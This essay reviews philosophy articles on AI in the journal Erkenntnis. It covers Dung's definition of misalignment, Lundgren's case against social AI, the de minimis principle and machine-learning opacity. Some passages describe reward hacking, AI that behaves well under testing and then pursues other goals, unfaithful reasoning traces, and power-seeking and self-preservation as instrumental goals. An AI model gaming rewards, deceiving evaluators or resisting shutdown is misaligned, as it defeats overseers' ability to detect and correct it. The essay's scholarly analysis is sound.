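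Dung calls his definition of the alignment problem an explication, a term he takes from Carnap, the journal's co-founder. An explication replaces a loose idea with a more precise one that is useful for some purpose. Dung defines the problem as how to build AI systems that try to do what their designers want. A chess program that tries to win but loses to mediocre players is therefore weak, not misaligned. A system that behaves well only because someone controls it is not aligned, just as a coerced employee may not share the employer's goals.

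Dung then argued that some existing systems were misaligned. Developers had used human ratings to train ChatGPT to be accurate and inoffensive, but it still made confident false statements and sometimes produced offensive ones. Game-playing programs collected reward in ways their designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking. A boat in a racing game, for example, might circle the same three bonus targets forever instead of finishing the race.

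Dung concluded from these cases that misalignment can be hard to detect, predict and remedy, and that it does not depend on one architecture or training method. In his view, it also tends to make a system less useful and is the default result of building AI by machine learning. He concluded that the risk grows with capability, because more capable systems could do more damage if misaligned and he expected them to be harder to align.

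Dung's own chess example creates a problem for his chatbot case. In January 2023, ChatGPT could insist that 47 is larger than 64. It may have been trying to give the right answer and been bad at arithmetic, in which case it was no more misaligned than the losing chess program. Dung's argument requires that it was aiming at something else, such as text that resembles human writing or that raters like. That is plausible, given how its developers trained it, but the false answer doesn't show it. Reward hacking is better evidence of misalignment, because the boat is very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

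Another difficulty is that companies have a commercial reason to remove misalignment if it makes their products less useful. This should help with faults that customers notice, but much less with a system that behaves well during testing and pursues something else later, and such systems are why the difficulty of detection is so important.

Dung's arithmetic example is now out of date, since evidence that Millière and Buckner collected in 2026 shows leading models matching or exceeding humans on benchmarks in advanced mathematics. But the same evidence supports his claim about detection. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the quality of that reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct, so reading it is not a reliable way to find out what a system is doing.

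Dung also described the argument that misaligned AI could disempower or destroy humanity, though he did not try to settle whether its two main premises are true. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The second is that power and self-preservation are useful for most goals, so an advanced system would have a reason to seek both. He added that even a low probability deserves attention when so much is at stake. Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson discussed that last point in general terms in an *Erkenntnis* article on the *de minimis* principle, according to which people may ignore sufficiently small risks.

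For Dung, a system's goal is whatever best explains and predicts its behaviour, so none of this requires a machine with a rich inner life. A philosopher could deny that the racing boat has desires and still worry about a more powerful system with the same fault.

Dung's definition of misalignment also excludes many harms, because it covers only departures from what a system's designers wanted. A video app that keeps people up until 2 a.m. is aligned in this sense if its designers wanted viewing time. Dung treats whose values a system should serve as a separate ethical problem.

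### Lundgren's case against social AI

*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, Lundgren's article in *Erkenntnis*, addresses an ethical problem of that kind. It defines social AI as "intelligent systems that are made to interact socially with human beings". This includes robots and systems without bodies, such as Samantha in the film *Her*. It excludes a program that decides who gets a bank loan, even though the decision may matter more to the applicant than any conversation with a chatbot.

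Lundgren argues that although social AI may outperform humans in some respects, this is not sufficient reason to replace a receptionist or a carer with it. He gives three sets of pro tanto reasons against introducing social AI, then considers three situations that might override them. He concludes that its use is justified only in a very limited set of cases. Even then, he thinks its social and informational capabilities should be limited and that it should follow certain social codes.

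The argument depends on pro tanto reasons, which still count when other reasons outweigh them. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to care for a sick child, for example, still owes the friend a phone call. In the same way, a good case for using a care robot does not cancel the reasons against it. The restrictions in the last part of Lundgren's argument therefore make sense, because they can reduce the harm that remains when the robot is justified overall.

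For his conclusion to hold, the reasons against social AI must apply to nearly all of it and be weighty enough that lower costs or better performance will not ordinarily outweigh them. The list of exceptions must also be nearly complete. If an opponent found a fourth common situation in which the benefits outweigh those reasons, this would not refute any of them, but the set of acceptable cases would no longer be so small.

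### A robot seal at three in the morning

Paro is a robot in the form of a plush baby seal that reacts when people stroke or hug it. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* reports that some care homes use it and that studies have found improvements in patients' well-being. Suppose a resident with dementia wakes up frightened at three in the morning, in a home where two staff are looking after forty people. An aide gives her the seal, and she strokes it, calms down and goes back to sleep.

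Lundgren's framework starts with the reasons against using the seal. The resident may think that it is alive, and nobody is in a good position to correct her. The manager may also notice that the nights have become quieter and decide that one member of staff is enough. In the seal's favour, she was frightened and both members of staff were busy. Whether that outweighs the reasons against the seal depends largely on what it replaced. The case for it is weak if an aide was free to sit with her, but much stronger if she would otherwise have lain awake alone.

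The robot seal has to sense touch, but it doesn't have to talk, recognise the woman's face or store what she says, so those capabilities could be left out. A version that could talk about her late husband might comfort her more, but it would also collect intimate information from someone who cannot properly consent. A suitable social code might forbid the seal to whimper when she puts it down.

Such a code should probably vary with the AI's role. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that how we should design and treat social AI depends on the role it fills, because people already judge teachers, employers and neighbours by different norms. For example, a robot tutor may have to tell a pupil that an essay is bad, while a robot companion would break a rule by volunteering the same opinion. Lundgren could accept this and let the weight of his reasons vary from role to role,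 but his conclusions would then depend less on the general case against social AI. He and N. A. Nuñez-Hernández have since written about one such role in an article on whether automated therapy is dignified.

A companion chatbot for a healthy but lonely adult is harder to justify than the seal, because there is no emergency and other people could in principle provide the company. Its selling points are that it talks well and remembers everything, the kinds of capability Lundgren wants to limit.

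The best objection to Lundgren is that human help available "in principle" may not be available in practice. Many lonely people will have no visitor this week whether or not they use a chatbot. Lundgren could treat the absence of human help as overriding his reasons. But loneliness and shortages of carers are common, and if they justify social AI wherever they occur, the acceptable cases are no longer very limited.

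Lundgren could answer that such shortages are partly a matter of choice. A government that can buy robot seals has less reason to train and pay more carers, and it may later cite the shortage as proof that it needs the seals. This is a good argument against planning elderly care around social AI, and Lundgren's question is about replacing people in the labour market. It is a much weaker argument against giving someone a robot seal at night when no carer is available.

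## The AI articles within the journal's wider work

Most of what *Erkenntnis* publishes is not about AI. The Philosophy Paperboy, a website that tracks new philosophy articles, lists 29 articles that the journal published online between 22 January and 25 March 2026. Researcher.Life, another index, lists four more from April. None of the 33 titles mentions AI, machine learning or robots.

In spring 2024 the journal's *Online first articles* page listed 49 items dating back to November 2023. Two of them concern AI: Dung's article on consciousness tests and Gross's *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology* (2024). A list of 33 articles from March to July 2025 has no title about AI.

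These samples can't give a reliable rate. They cover only parts of each year, stop in April 2026, and omit Lundgren's 2025 article on social AI. An article can also discuss machines at length under a title about desire or introspection. An article's year can depend on whether one uses the date it went online or the date of its issue. Gross's went online in January 2024, but Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* places it in the fourth issue of volume 90, in 2025. Still, if AI had become a major subject for the journal by early 2026, at least a few of those 33 titles would probably refer to it.

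### Knowledge, logic and small risks

A search of the journal for "safety" may turn up papers on epistemology. Zaar (2025), in *Does Safety Entail Context-Sensitivity?*, discusses the view that people know something only if their belief is safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false. Someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but not a safe one. Zaar concludes that one can accept this condition without accepting that the standards for "knowing" vary with the context.

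In logic, Jockwich Martinez (2025) constructs classical and non-classical set theories within one mathematical framework in *Logical Pluralism via Mathematical Convergence*, as a new approach to the view that more than one logic is correct. Other recent articles discuss the work of Carnap, one of the journal's founders. Philosophers often mention his 1952 system of inductive logic but seldom use it. Kuipers (2025) argues in *Combining Bayes and Carnap* that in some cases it works well alongside Bayesian methods. An article from March 2026 compares Carnap's linguistic frameworks with Thomas Kuhn's paradigms.

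Lundgren has also written for the journal on a subject much closer to its wider work than social AI is, the *de minimis* principle that people may ignore sufficiently improbable risks. Lundgren and Stefánsson rejected the principle in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), published in *Risk Analysis*. In 2023 they returned to it in *Erkenntnis* to answer the philosopher Martin Smith, who had tried to rescue it by measuring risks by their abnormality. An outcome is abnormal in Smith's sense if it would need a special explanation, as when a twenty-minute bus ride takes an hour. Losing a hand of poker to better cards needs no such explanation. Smith would ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and then calculate expected utility from ordinary probabilities as usual.

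Under a probability threshold, whether someone may ignore a risk can depend on how they describe it. Smith's version solves this problem. Suppose people may ignore any risk below 1 in 15,000, and a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two kinds of asbestos. The owner may ignore the risk of each kind separately, but not the risk of finding either, since the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. Abnormality doesn't add up this way, because finding one kind or the other is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two.

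Lundgren and Stefánsson reply with a choice between two playground paints that are identical except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. If the risk is abnormal enough to ignore, the paints count as equally good, even though the harmless one is never worse and sometimes better. Smith could let ignored risks break ties, but if the harmless paint cost a penny more, there would be no tie, and the harmful paint would be the better choice under the theory.

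Their example of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, is more damaging. Extreme radon levels are both more abnormal and more dangerous than moderate ones, so a threshold of abnormality could exclude the worst outcomes first. The medical examples are weaker. Lundgren and Stefánsson call diabetes abnormal by definition because it departs from normal bodily function, but Smith's notion concerns what would need explaining given the evidence. A disease can be abnormal in the first sense without being very abnormal in the second.

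### Machine learning as a scientific method

*Erkenntnis* has also published articles about AI as a research tool. Many of these concern deep neural networks, programs with several layers of simple units whose settings change during training. Such a network can predict very accurately and still be opaque, meaning that people cannot readily work out how it reaches its answers.

In an article published online in 2022, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that opacity limits what scientists can learn from a network. They are responding to Emily Sullivan's argument that scientists can use networks to understand the world without understanding the networks any better than they do now. Sullivan thinks the real obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. She compares the network to a subroutine that computes factorials. A climate scientist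 needs to know that the subroutine turns 5 into 120, but not how it does the multiplication.

Räz and Beisbart reply that scientists know what the factorial function is but don't know in the same way what a network computes. Their example is a network that classifies handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel is black or white, there are 2<sup>784</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>236</sup>. The standard data set gives the correct digit for 70,000 of them. Nobody can write down the rule that would classify all the others correctly, and the rule the network follows is too complicated to survey.

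No one fully understood, either, why networks do so well on images they have not seen. Räz and Beisbart cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who randomly shuffled the labels on training images. The networks still learned the training sets, which they could do only by memorising them. It is therefore puzzling that networks that can memorise random labels find a general pattern when the labels are correct.

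A network may also predict well for the wrong reasons. In a well-known case, a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because doctors had treated them more intensively. Räz and Beisbart conclude that unless scientists understand networks better, they can use them to get predictions and useful hints but not to explain why things actually happen. They allow that networks can give a weaker kind of understanding, such as knowledge of which things tend to go together.

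One remedy they suggest is to prove limits on how badly a network can do on new cases. This might not catch the asthma error, because such proofs usually assume that new cases resemble the training data. As long as hospitals kept giving asthma patients extra care, the model's predictions would stay accurate. It took medical knowledge to see that the rule was dangerous, which supports Sullivan's emphasis on the link between model and world. But somebody also had to discover that the model was using the rule, which is the kind of understanding Räz and Beisbart want.

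The disagreement is smaller than it first looks. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan accepts that a model must be more transparent when its mistakes would be more serious. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) is more conciliatory, arguing that the value of neural networks for understanding depends on what counts as understanding and on how people use the networks.

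Gross thinks much of this debate wrongly assumes a choice between machine learning, which predicts, and older methods, which explain. His evidence is a 2019 study of microRNAs, short molecules that make genes less active by binding to the messenger molecules that carry the genes' instructions. To predict which genes a microRNA will suppress, biologists need to know how tightly it binds to each possible site.

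David Bartel's group at MIT measured binding strength in test tubes for six microRNAs, each with 262,144 short sequences. They could not do this for every microRNA, so they trained a neural network to estimate the remaining values. Its estimates went into a biochemical model, a set of equations describing how microRNAs attach to messengers, detach from them and speed up their destruction. The group trained the two models together, reducing both the network's errors about binding strength and the biochemical model's errors about how far gene activity fell in human cells. When they tested the combined model on microRNAs outside the training set and in a different line of human cells, it did 50% better than the best existing tools.

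Here the network supplies numbers to a model of a causal process, and Gross concludes that it contributes to the explanation. A critic could object that this leaves the chemistry of binding unexplained. Gross answers that every explanation stops somewhere, and that biologists who study gene regulation don't usually explain how individual parts of the molecules bond. They would accept the same numbers from a laboratory measurement, which wouldn't explain the binding either.

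The network's estimates are only partly comparable to measurements, because it works out the value for a new microRNA from data on others rather than by measuring the molecule itself. Gross discusses a similar hybrid in climate science that failed at temperatures outside the range of its training data. Bartel's group tested their model on new microRNAs, so its estimates deserve some trust, though less for a microRNA quite unlike those in the experiments.

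Gross also suggests that machine learning may become a new form of theory in biology. This claim has weaker support, since it relies heavily on how the biologists describe their own aims, and Gross admits that part of the interpretation is vague.

The journal still publishes work on the problem of induction, which Grelling left unsolved in the first volume. Gerhard Schurz, who published an article on it there in March 2024, defends a method called meta-induction, in which a forecaster compares the available methods of prediction and gives more weight to those with better records. Mathematical results on combining forecasts, some from machine learning theory, show that in the long run meta-induction does about as well as the best available method, but not that any available method will do well.

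In all these articles, the scientist is the one who understands or fails to understand, so the authors can leave open whether a network has goals or experiences. Authors who treat a machine as a possible mind have to answer that question. Both groups face the problem of shortcuts, since a model that is right about pneumonia patients for the wrong reason resembles a robot programmed to pass Dung's tests. But doctors could check the model's rule about asthma against what they already knew about the disease, while nobody has a comparable way to check whether a machine is conscious.

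### Where other journals publish more

*Philosophical Studies*, another general journal of analytic philosophy, devoted an issue to AI safety in 2025 (volume 182, number 7). The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 articles in it. The five *Erkenntnis* articles on AI by Butlin, Räz and Beisbart, Dung, Gross, and Lundgren appeared over about five years. Because a special issue is a deliberate collection, it is a poor guide to what *Philosophical Studies* usually publishes.

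Three articles in the issue concern turning an AI system off: *Shutdown-seeking AI*, *The shutdown problem* and *Off-switching not guaranteed*. Others deal with deception by generative AI, lie detectors for language models, and whether AI safety conflicts with the welfare of AI systems. Another discusses instrumental convergence, the usual name for the premise about power and self-preservation in the argument for catastrophic risk that Dung described. The issue also includes sceptical articles, such as David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

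*Synthese* has interests closer to those of *Erkenntnis*. It published Dung's article on misalignment and the work by López-Rubio and Ratti on a trade-off between prediction and explanation that Gross disputes. Its themed collection *Epistemic Agency in the Age of AI* closed to submissions on 1 February 2026. The "agency" in the title is mainly human. The editors define it as the ability to form and revise beliefs, share knowledge and be recognised as someone who knows things, and they asked how opaque AI systems help or hinder it. Their topics include responsibility for beliefs, the use of AI in science and whether AI systems can reason.

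There is also a specialist journal, *Philosophy of AI*, which the German information service FID Philosophie publishes. Its papers do not have to fit into an older field.

Someone who follows AI safety would miss a good deal by reading only *Erkenntnis*, especially the work on shutdown, deception and whose values a system should follow. The journal offers detailed work on questions that underlie those debates, often in articles that are not about AI. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, for example, develops the view that an organism desires something when its reward system treats that thing as a reward. Anyone using the theory to judge whether a program trained with rewards wants anything would have to decide whether the program has a reward system in the same sense.
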